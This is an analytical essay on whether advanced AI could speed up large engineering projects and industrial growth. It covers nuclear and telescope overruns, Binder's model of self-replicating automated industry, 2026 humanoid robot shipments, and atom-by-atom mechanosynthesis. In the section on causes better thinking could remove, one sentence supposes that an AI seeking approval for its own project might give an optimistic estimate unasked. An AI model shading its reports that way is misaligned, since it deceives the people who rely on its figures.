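A 500-megawatt solar farm consists of about a million nearly identical panels. Factories make and test the panels before they reach the site, and the crew repeats the same few tasks until it is very good at them, so Wright's law applies within a single project. If the mounting method is wrong, the crew finds out in the first rows and can change it for the others. The finished part of the farm can often generate electricity for sale while the crew builds the rest.

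A nuclear plant produces no electricity until almost all of it works. Suppose it has 20 major systems, each with a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are ready on time is 12 per cent. If a solar farm has 20 separate fields with the same odds, on average 18 start on time and the farm earns most of its expected income.

The Boston University researchers also found a significantly higher risk of cost escalation in projects larger than 1,561 megawatts, according to Hurley. That threshold is slightly less than the output of one reactor of the type Britain is building at Hinkley Point.

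But solar farms are also much less novel, because panel makers dealt with most of the first-of-a-kind problems decades ago in their own factories. Dividing a new technology into modules doesn't remove those problems. The American company NuScale designed a small reactor that a factory could build in large numbers. The estimated cost of its first power plant, in Idaho, rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion before construction had begun, and the project's backers cancelled it in 2023.

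A large new reactor can also be built quickly. In Japan, the first advanced boiling water reactor, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, began supplying electricity to the grid in January 1996, a little over three years after construction started. Its builders had experience with similar reactors, planned the work in detail and lifted large prefabricated sections into place. This is some of the best evidence that good planning can prevent long delays. But the reactor was an improved version of a familiar type, so its share of new technology was probably fairly low by RAND's measure.

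### Hinkley Point C

In April 2007 the head of the energy company EDF's British business said that its first new nuclear plant in Britain would be running before Christmas 2017, as Watts (2026), in *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, recalls. The company decided to build Hinkley Point C, a plant with two reactors in Somerset, in 2016. EDF has since changed the estimates several times:

| Year of estimate | Cost in 2015 prices | Expected start of first reactor |
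|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £18 billion | 2025 |
| 2019 | £21.5–22.5 billion | 2025, with a risk of delay |
| 2021 | £22–23 billion | 2026 |
| 2022 | £25–26 billion | 2027 |
| 2024 | £31–34 billion | 2029–2031 |
| 2026 | £35–36 billion | 2030–2031 |

The cost of Hinkley Point C has doubled since the company decided to build it, so the cost-growth ratio is now about 0.5. This happened even though France, Finland and China had all started building the same type of reactor, the *European pressurised water reactor* (EPR), before it. According to *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the Finnish and French reactors cost about four times their original estimates and were each more than a decade late. The two in China were five years late.

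Much of the trouble at Hinkley Point came from starting before the design was ready. When EDF decided to go ahead in 2016, it had completed only about 10 per cent of the detailed design. EDF reports that it then had to make 7,000 changes to get British regulators' approval, and that these added 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. Enough copies of a capable AI could have finished the detailed design and checked it against the published rules before anyone poured concrete, though regulators would still have had to decide whether the design complied.

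Some problems appeared only in operation. One of the Chinese reactors, Taishan 1, started commercial operation in 2018. In 2021 its operators found damaged fuel rods and shut it down for about a year. By the end of 2024, it had been available to produce only 59 per cent of its maximum possible output since starting operation, compared with 80 per cent for its twin.

### Copying it at Sizewell

Britain is now repeating the Hinkley Point design at Sizewell C in Suffolk, which makes it a useful test of how much a finished design reduces overruns and delays. When the government approved the project in July 2025, engineers had completed more than 99 per cent of the detailed design for Hinkley Point's buildings and 85 per cent for its mechanical systems. Sizewell can directly reuse about 85 per cent of the above-ground design. Many of the same companies will supply the parts, and half the workforce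 is supposed to come with experience from Hinkley Point.

Sizewell's builders expect the plant to cost 22 per cent less than the lowest current estimate for Hinkley Point, because they will have a nearly complete design, an existing supply chain and experienced workers. For the same reasons, they plan to have the first reactor running 111 months after the groundworks are complete, compared with 132 to 144 months at Hinkley Point. That would cut the time by 16 to 23 per cent, but the work would still take more than nine years.

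These are forecasts, and the builders have an interest in low ones. The National Audit Office relied on the company's own analysis instead of making a separate estimate. The company has at least high confidence in about 60 per cent of its costs. It is least sure about the work it can't copy from Hinkley Point, which makes up 15 per cent of the total and includes the tunnels for cooling water and the foundations, since the soil is different at Sizewell. It has only medium confidence in the cost of installing pipes, cables and machinery, partly because the builders at Hinkley Point had not yet done enough of this work to learn from.

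The company's forecasts have a midpoint of about £40.5 billion in 2024–25 prices, with the whole plant running by October 2039. About one forecast in ten is above £47.7 billion, which corresponds to a finish in August 2043. The National Audit Office considers it good practice that the company used several methods of risk analysis and let its designs mature before the final decision, but it warns that nobody has yet built a plant of this type without delays or cost increases.

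Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was more pessimistic. Its *Sizewell C* (2026), published in October, calls it "highly likely" that costs will rise above the baseline. Better engineering would not solve the committee's other concern, that private investors have too little reason to keep costs down because consumers and taxpayers carry most of the risk.

Sizewell also shows that passing on what a project has learned takes effort. Its builders needed an agreement to see Hinkley Point's confidential records, and in November 2025 they paid £1.6 billion under it. The sum is a poor measure of the information's value, because the parties set it to make up for a promised cut in the price of Hinkley Point's electricity. Copies of one AI working on both sites could immediately share everything they learned, if the owners allowed it.

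### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA's James Webb Space Telescope was the first of its kind, and it had to work at the first attempt because it observes from about 1.5 million kilometres away, where astronauts could not repair it as they had Hubble. Its 6.5-metre mirror and tennis-court-sized sunshield were too big to fit in any rocket, so engineers designed them to launch folded and open in space. NASA counted 344 parts or actions whose failure could have ruined the mission. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work was only 71 per cent. For a 97 per cent chance, each could fail only about once in 10,000 attempts.

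The James Webb Space Telescope launched in December 2021, and everything essential worked. When NASA set the telescope's official budget in 2009, it expected to spend about $5 billion and launch in June 2014. The final cost was about $9.7 billion, nearly twice that, and the launch was seven and a half years late.

Much of the James Webb Space Telescope's delay and cost overrun was avoidable. An independent panel concluded in 2010 that the early problems came from budgeting and management rather than the technology. In 2018, another panel reviewed mistakes made during assembly. Technicians had cleaned valves with the wrong solvent and applied too much voltage to some sensors, and fasteners had come loose from the sunshield's cover in a test. The reviewers estimated that such mistakes had added about $600 million to the budget and 18 months to the schedule, a fifth of the total delay. An AI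 that watched every step could probably have prevented most of them.

The telescope's success also depended on a lot of testing, some of it slow. In 2017 engineers kept the mirror and instruments in a giant vacuum chamber in Houston for about 100 days, and spent much of that time cooling them down and warming them up again. Engineers found the loose fasteners by shaking the spacecraft with loud noise to imitate a launch. Better reasoning might have identified the fasteners as a weak point, but NASA would have been reckless to launch without the test.

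### Which causes better thinking could remove

A superintelligence could help most with inadequate planning. Companies start building with half-finished designs partly because engineers are expensive. RAND put the cost of a full design at 10 per cent or more of the cost of a plant, and companies hesitate to spend that much on something they may never build. If copies of an AI could do the work for a small fraction of the price, a company could complete designs for several versions of a plant, at several sites, before choosing one.

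Poor coordination also causes delays. Contractors wait for each other, order parts too late and install things in the wrong sequence. A single AI system that tracked every part and worker could prevent much of this, but it would need accurate information from the site, which is often missing, and the authority to direct contractors.

AI could also correct honest optimism by comparing each estimate with thousands of earlier ones, but it would not automatically remove the motive to give a low estimate. A manager who wants a project approved can ask an AI for a more optimistic figure, as managers asked RAND's estimators, and an AI seeking approval for its own project might give one without being asked.

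Other causes depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Engineers have to drill to find out what lies under a site, run a new process long enough to see what builds up in its pipes, and run a new reactor to see how its fuel wears. An AI could decide where to drill and which pipes to watch, and leave room for extra equipment in case something goes wrong. That would make surprises less expensive, but it would not show in advance which ones will happen.

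On average, the plants in RAND's data spent 25 months in research and development, 14 in project definition, 20 in engineering, 24 in construction and 7 in start-up, for a total of 90 months if the stages are counted separately. If AI made the first three stages instantaneous, 31 months would remain, so the project would go roughly 2.9 times faster. The real gain would be smaller because research and development includes experiments and some stages overlapped. It would be larger if AI also sped up construction, for example with robots that work day and night.

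A new technology may also need more than one plant before it works well. Merrow and colleagues expected the second plant to perform much better than the first, but only if its designers waited to see how the first one ran. They warned that building the next plants too early would waste much of what could be learned from the first. Building and starting up three plants in a row, at 31 months each, would take almost eight years, even if redesign took no time. Building several different first plants side by side could reduce the number of rounds, but it would mean paying for some that fail.

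## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Many delays in research and construction come from equipment shortages. A laboratory with two furnaces can heat only a few samples a day, and engineers may wait months for their turn in a chip factory. Robots that could do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction would reduce these shortages, because they could make more robots, which would then build more laboratories and factories.

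The possibility that automated industry could copy itself is the best reply to people who expect physical bottlenecks to hold AI back, because it doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. AI about as capable as a good human worker would be enough, as long as there were many copies of it and enough robots for them to control. The speed of growth then depends on the *doubling time*, which is how long the stock of machines, or an economy's physical output, takes to double. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes a year and less than five months if each takes two weeks.

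### Von Neumann's growth rate

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. A table shows, for example, how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses, and how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy of interlinked industries could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

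Suppose an economy has only two industries, foundries that make metal and workshops that make machines. A machine in a foundry produces 10 tonnes of metal a year. A machine in a workshop produces two new machines a year and uses 5 tonnes of metal for each. Making 100 machines a year takes 50 machines in workshops, plus another 50 in foundries to produce the 500 tonnes of metal they need. So 100 machines can make another 100 in a year.

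In general, if a workshop machine makes w machines a year, each machine contains m tonnes of metal, a foundry machine makes f tonnes a year, and a fraction d of all machines wears out each year, the maximum growth rate is

g = 1 / (1/w + m/f) − d

and the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g. In the example g is 1 per year without wear, so the economy doubles in about eight months, because the new machines start making machines themselves before the year is over. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, doubling takes about nine months. Making the workshops twice as fast raises g only from 1 to 1.33, since the foundries are no faster than before.

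The economy grows this fast only if it has the right mix of industries. With 90 machines in foundries and 10 in workshops, it can make only 20 new machines in the first year, and most of its metal goes to waste. It has to build up its workshops before it can grow at the full rate.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for about 400 American industries, using government tables for 2017. In his version the equation is

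x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A gives the goods each industry uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs in place. Only one value of g gives a solution with positive output in every industry, and that value is the maximum growth rate.

Binder supposes that AI can do all human work but that no other technology improves. Robots and computers replace the workers, and every industry goes on using its 2017 methods. The first part of his series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds one obstacle after another. Converted to months, the doubling times are:

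| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| + the cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| + more equipment for mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| + time to build and install equipment | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| + people consuming about half of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The last column is a theoretical maximum, because machines need some maintenance. In his article, Binder gives a shorter time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Tables for other advanced economies give similar growth rates.

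An automated industry could grow much faster than today's economy, mainly because today's economy reinvests very little. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in them, but this limit would disappear if factories could also make their workers. In an economy arranged to grow as fast as possible, machinery would make up 17 per cent of output instead of today's 1 per cent, and construction almost 20 per cent instead of 5.

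Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. If it works around the clock, doing the work of someone who earns $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The doubling time is much longer, because a larger stock of robots also needs more mines, smelters, power plants and factories, which take longer to pay back. In Binder's tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours. This doesn't support his article's claim that such a rise would not slow growth significantly.

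Energy slows growth more than metals do. Building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. If industry ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, it would double in about a year and a half, compared with less than 11 months on fossil fuels at today's costs. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage is too little, so doubling on solar power with today's technology would probably take longer.

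### When factories take time to build

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. This matters more the faster an economy grows. Let r be the growth rate that an industry would have if new equipment worked immediately, and L the delay before it does. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives the actual growth rate for an economy with a single industry:

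g = r × e^(−gL)

With r at 0.8 per year, the economy doubles in about 10 months with no delay and in 17 months with a one-year delay. If an AI makes the factories ten times as productive, the doubling time falls to one month with no delay, but only to five months with a one-year delay. Growth with the delay is therefore just over three times as fast as before. Output can still double in less time than it takes to finish a factory, because the owners start more and more factories while the first ones are under construction.

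Binder's later estimates include this kind of delay. He removes the time companies spend on permits and assumes robots build as fast as the quickest crews so far, but he leaves in the time concrete takes to harden and furnace linings take to cure.

Binder also considers what owners would do if robot labour were almost free. They could remove offices and canteens, buy cheap machines that wear out quickly, and return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 might employ ten times as many workers as a modern one but use much less machinery for each tonne of steel. With such changes, Binder's central estimate for the doubling time is four to eight months. He is less sure of this than of the one-year figure, partly because nobody has tested how much cheaper and less durable manufacturers could make their machines.

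An engineer who commented on that part of the series estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks, mostly because everything in it would be five times smaller. Small machines move over shorter distances, so many processes go faster, though the engineer named ovens and electric motors as exceptions. A tiny industry would also have to build larger machines before it could make much that people want.

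### Starting from today's economy

In terms of the two-industry example, the present economy has too few workshops. It makes plenty of consumer goods but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. Binder therefore also calculated the fastest way to get from the present mix of industries to the fast-growing one while keeping people's consumption at its current level.

Machinery and metals could double within months. Electricity, which Binder considers the best single measure of the size of the economy, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Scrapping houses and shops for their materials would save at most a few months. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

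These years would come on top of any time AI developers need to make robots as skilled as human workers. They also overlap with the "year or two" in which Cotra expected AI agents to invent molecular nanotechnology. On Binder's figures, AI that had only just learned to do all physical work would have an industrial base not much larger than today's during that year or two, although it could devote a bigger share of that base to research.

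### A solar grid that pays for itself in days

With better technology than today's, growth might be much faster. Binder looked for a limit using the *energy payback time*, which is how long an energy system takes to produce the energy needed to build another one. For today's solar panels it is about a year, and most of the energy used to build them goes into making them last for decades. An industry that doubles every few weeks would not need such durable panels, because after a year the old ones would be a negligible part of the total.

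Binder's panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, including the staples. Two very thin layers of *perovskite*, a family of crystals that absorb light well, turn sunlight into electricity. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. Aluminium cables carry the electricity 1,000 kilometres. Each part only has to last one year.

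Making all this takes about 900,000 joules for each watt of average power. A watt is one joule per second, so the system repays its energy in 900,000 seconds, or about 10 days. If everything else were free and instantaneous, the energy supply could double in 0.69 times that, or about a week. Two further costs lengthen this:

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, batteries and cables | 7 days |
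| + time that materials spend in processing | 9 days |
| + energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |

The processing delays are short because Binder assumes that the factories are next to each other and that robots are always available. Most steps take hours, though refining copper and nickel takes about a week. New solar panels also can't generate power until sunrise.

The factories matter more. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes as much energy as goes into the aluminium it makes in 16 days. This adds little to the total today, since companies use a cell for years. But if everything doubles every 16 days, the average cell is only about 23 days old, so building the cells adds roughly 70 per cent to the energy needed for the aluminium.

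Binder made the same calculation for systems without storage and systems that use their power on the spot. Even when he added up to twelve days of transport delay between steps, the doubling times for all these designs stayed between about ten days and a month.

Several parts of the design are unproven:

- Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale. They would have to survive a year outdoors under a thin film.
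- The batteries need a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. A year has 8,760. Simpler catalysts exist, and Binder estimates that they would lower the share of stored energy that the batteries return from 55 to 50 per cent.
- The best material for the power converters, silicon carbide, grows too slowly for such a fast-growing industry. Binder replaces it with ordinary silicon, which makes the iron core of each converter about 2.7 times heavier.
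- At roughly five times the power that humanity now uses, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than all known reserves contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that designers could do without caesium.

The catalyst and the silicon are fairly minor problems because both have cheap substitutes. The panel is a bigger problem. Engineers could test whether it lasts a year by leaving it outside for a year. If they understood what makes it fail, they could age it ten times faster and finish the test in perhaps five weeks. Binder used an AI model to estimate how light the factories could be. Most were between one and six times lighter than present ones relative to their output, which is optimistic but not absurd. The estimate for the transport vehicle factories is less plausible, because Binder's vehicles would repay their energy 19 times faster than today's trucking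 industry does.

Even if every part of the calculation is correct, it shows only that energy would not stop an economy from doubling in weeks. Some other industry may take longer to double. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably would not, but vehicles, robots and chips might.

### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the Forethought scenario in which AI coaches manual workers, reached similar conclusions about the first years. That coaching is the first of their three stages. In the second, robots take over the physical work and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things from atoms and molecules.

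The estimate that the first stage could raise physical output tenfold comes from multiplying three guesses. Better instructions would make workers twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and office workers who lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. The product is twelve, rounded to about ten. But the guesses probably overlap, since good management is one reason workers are productive. Twice as many manual workers would also produce twice as much only if they had enough machines and materials. The first stage needs only AI that thinks and gives advice, so it could begin early, but tenfold looks high for an economy that still has its old factories.

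For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' first doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their buildings and equipment are worth, so factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly and for savings on human labour, they again arrive at about a year. They call both estimates rough, and they conclude more cautiously at the end of their appendix that early doublings would take "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

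Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper with practice, in line with Wright's law. They guess from the records of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take 18 months in total, and the three after that nine months. After about six years, there would have been 30 doublings, enough to turn 100,000 robots into 100 trillion, and the next doubling would take less than half a day. Davidson and Hadshar put the limit at about 100 trillion robots because that many would use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

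This calculation extends learning curves over a billionfold increase in output, far beyond anything in the data. It also treats cheaper production as faster production. A tenfold fall in the cost of factories makes growth only about three times faster under Binder's formula for delays, if each factory takes a year to build. Cheap robots might build factories sooner, but that would require a separate improvement.

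Davidson and Hadshar use animals to argue that very short doubling times are possible. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double in about a day under ideal conditions. Flies have brains and respond to their surroundings, which makes them a better model for a robot than bacteria. But Davidson and Hadshar admit that a fly can't follow instructions or build a power station. It also lives on fruit and yeast that already contain the molecules it needs, while a robot factory has to start with ore. Their more cautious example is rats, whose populations double in about six weeks, but rats also get the molecules they need from their food.

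### Robot production in late 2026

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Third-quarter shipments were about 45 per cent above the average for the first two quarters.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of the year vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives totals of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese companies. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another industry body put China's shipments at over 40,000. Counterpoint's figure for the half-year was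 almost four times that of a year earlier.

If robot production kept growing fourfold every year, it would rise from about 64,000 a year now to 16 million a year in four years, enough for the numbers in Binder's model. But most robots in 2026 are not building anything. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, shops and public venues, although Chinese manufacturers are also testing robots on factory lines.

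Some companies can already double their total output quickly. *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT finished its 5,000th personal robot on 25 October and its 10,000th two weeks later. At the same pace, the next doubling would take four weeks and the one after that eight. A new product can double in number this fast because its maker gets parts, electricity and workers from a much larger economy, but an industry that has to make all of these for itself can't double as quickly.

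### Automating factories or automating research

AI could also speed up growth by doing research while people keep working in the factories. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares automating research with automating production and finds that automating production speeds up growth more reliably.

If machines can do all the work of production, output is roughly proportional to the number of machines, and its growth depends on how many machines each one can build in a year. The number of machines grows by the same percentage every year if technology stays the same, and by a rising percentage if technology improves. With improving technology, the number might double in the first year and triple in the second.

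Research is harder to speed up because new ideas become more difficult to find. A common formula for the rate at which technology improves is

growth of technology ∝ A^(−β) × R^λ

where A is the level of technology and R the amount of research. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra researchers help. Estimates for the whole US economy put λ/β at about one third. This means that every doubling of technology requires eight times as much research just to maintain the same rate of progress. If people still do the work of production, doubling the level of technology roughly doubles output, which pays for only twice as many research machines. Progress therefore slows down again after an initial burst.

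The burst could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the AI chips of early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The number of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Computer chips are also an exception to the pattern, with a ratio of about 5 instead of one third, so chip research could keep accelerating. But Trammell and Korinek also describe models in which adding researchers eventually stops helping, for example because experiments have to be done one after another.

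Automating both would remove the shortage of research machines. If industry doubled every year, it could supply the eightfold increase in three years. Trammell and Korinek add that technology may improve partly through experience with making and using things, in which case a larger economy would also give the researchers more to learn from.

Limited natural resources would slow this down, but probably not by much at first, because they now account for less than 5 per cent of the economy's costs. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, which keeps this share at 5 per cent, an economy with fully automated production eventually grows 20 times as fast as its technology improves. If technology improved by 1 per cent a year, output would double about every three and a half years, more slowly than in Binder's main estimates.

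### Chips, leftover tasks and the will to build

Binder's tables are detailed, but they may still be too coarse to show a bottleneck. The figures for equipment cover only about 70 groups of industries, so each of the 400 industries gets the average of its group. An entry for machinery includes both ordinary lathes and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A single company makes those chip-printing machines, with parts from thousands of suppliers. Some readers of the series expect chip production to hold everything else back. Binder has not studied the question in detail, but he doubts it because chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs and companies could build extra capacity in advance.

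Older chips might be good enough for many robots, and they are much easier to make. But running the AI that controls the robots on older chips would take more chips and more electricity. Each new batch would also take at least three months, the time a wafer spends in the factory.

People might still have to do some of the work. Binder replies that if one task in 20 could not yet be automated, all the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before a shortage of people limited it. At one doubling a year this would take a little over four years, by which time AI might have learned the last task too. The argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but not for one such as polishing mirrors to a fraction of a nanometre, which few people can do and which takes years to learn. If the same few people went on doing the last twentieth of the work,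 output would rise only 3.6-fold, as in the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo (2026), who writes about AI and the economy, accepts that Binder has shown that rapid growth is possible but thinks the series provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair because von Neumann's growth rate is a maximum, and reaching it would require owners to reinvest everything and governments to let them build almost anywhere.

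Binder thinks competition would push countries toward fast growth. If two countries start with equal output and can grow at a rate of 0.8 per year by reinvesting everything, one that does so will produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half. A rival may therefore overtake a country that bans robot factories. Demand would also be plentiful, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the present output. These are reasons to expect fast growth once robots can do the work, though not necessarily the fastest possible. Governments have often accepted slower growth to protect jobs or the landscape, but they have never had to give up this much growth to do so.

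### Copying machines and inventing them

All of Binder's main estimates concern products that people already know how to make. The tables contain recipes for steel and cars, and the robots only have to follow them more often. Nobody has a recipe for a molecular assembler, so industrial growth would not produce one without further research.

Growth would help that research most where equipment is very expensive. A rich company could already afford a thousand robotic laboratories like A-Lab. A thousand chip factories would cost more than $10 trillion, and today's economy could not build them within a few years. An economy a hundred times larger, which Binder's figures would allow within about a decade, could afford them. Engineers could then try many designs for a chip factory or a fusion plant at once, and a failure would matter much less. Each round of tests would still have to wait for the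 previous round's results.

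## Molecular nanotechnology

Engineers have calculated in some detail what a molecular assembler could do. Most of these calculations come from *Nanosystems*, a 1992 technical book that Drexler based on his MIT doctoral thesis. It describes a desktop-sized factory that would build large objects, including more factories like it, with atomic precision.

### What *Nanosystems* proposes

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler instead proposes what he calls *mechanosynthesis*, in which a tool would hold each reactive molecule and press it against the workpiece at a chosen spot. Conveyors would bring in material, computers would control the movements, and larger arms would join small parts into bigger ones. Many of the parts would be *diamondoid*, meaning that strong bonds link their atoms in a dense network, as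 in diamond.

The parts need to be stiff because heat makes every tool tremble. If a tool is held with stiffness K, it typically strays from its intended position by

σ = √(k_B T / K)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature and a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is 0.02 nanometres. Suppose the neighbouring sites where a molecule could bond are 0.25 nanometres apart. The tool would then be closer to a wrong site about once in a billion attempts. At a tenth of that stiffness, it would happen about once in 20.

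Small machines are also fast. An arm a million times shorter has a millionth of the distance to cover, so at the same speed it makes a million times as many movements per second. Drexler calculated that each device could perform more than a million operations per second and a factory could build its own mass in under three hours.

All of this follows from known physics, provided that someone has the machines. But the formula covers only positioning errors, and a tool in exactly the right place may still cause the wrong reaction. Building the first machine would also take tools that nobody has. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that wants to build such a factory, the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to one appeared only in 2025.

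### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of these ideas was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a family of hollow carbon molecules. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange of letters that followed.

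Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers. A tool would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms are already bonded to each other. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the tool, the position or the target.

Smalley then asked what would guide the atoms instead. Enzymes can guide atoms, but he believed they work only in water, where nobody can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Without water, he wrote, the assembler would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that holding the molecules in the right place and at the right angle would do much of what an enzyme does. He also pointed out that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from gases.

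These objections, which questioned whether an assembler is possible at all, were weak. For example, some enzymes work in organic solvents, which counts against the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had not found one scientist willing to endorse that claim.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He expected that pushing two molecules together would usually cause an unwanted reaction, so the list of reactions that work reliably might be "very, very short". This objection is mostly about practicality, because a machine limited to a few reactions would be physically possible but might be unable to make anything useful, including its own parts.

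### The National Academies' assessment

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined Drexler's proposals in a review requested by Congress. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of that review, found that the arguments used accepted science but described machines that nobody could yet build. It did not call the proposals impossible. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.

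The committee compared this work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets and to present-day studies of space elevators. The comparison is apt because engineers later built the rockets but have not built an elevator. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how many reactions such machines could perform, how fast they would work, or how many errors they would make. It also could not identify the best line of research, and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

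### Building with single atoms

Researchers have moved single atoms since 1989, when a team at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. They used a *scanning tunnelling microscope*, which holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons jump across the gap. The current shows how far away the surface is, and the tip can also drag atoms along. The xenon atoms only rested on the metal and would have drifted away if the researchers had not cooled the metal to within about 4 kelvin of absolute zero. In 2008 a Japanese-led team wrote "Si" with 12 strongly bonded silicon atoms at room temperature, which took about an hour and a half. The method swapped atoms within a single layer, so it could not build upwards.

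The most important recent results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on the theory of mechanosynthesis for decades. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes the company's method. In a normal scanning tunneling microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so the tip's chemistry is unpredictable. CBN reverses the usual setup. It scatters identical molecules over a flat piece of silicon, where many of them stand upright on three legs, and moves a second, flat-topped piece of silicon, the workpiece, above them. Each upright molecule can act as a tip that images the workpiece and as a tool that reacts with it.

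To place two carbon atoms, the researchers do the following:

1. They choose an upright molecule that carries a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap.
2. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the workpiece, so that the silicon underneath can form new bonds.
3. They knock the iodine off the molecule with a higher voltage, which makes the carbon pair reactive.
4. They switch the voltage off and bring the two sides together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking a picture after every attempt, until something changes.
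5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to photograph the result.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this procedure to place nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added new pairs to ones already in place, which produced chains of four carbon atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on silicon without the protective layer of hydrogen and also removed silicon atoms. The success rates so far are:

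| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | 4 K | 27 of 28, but only 20 at the chosen spot |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on unprotected silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
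| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| The same | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These are very good results for chemistry on single molecules, but a factory would need far better ones. The chance of completing all four carbon steps on prepared sites without an error is about 70 per cent. Without error correction, a machine with a billion atoms would need an error rate below about one in a billion. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 4 per cent. Blue and colleagues did correct one kind of mistake by removing a silicon atom that had come loose and stayed on the surface.

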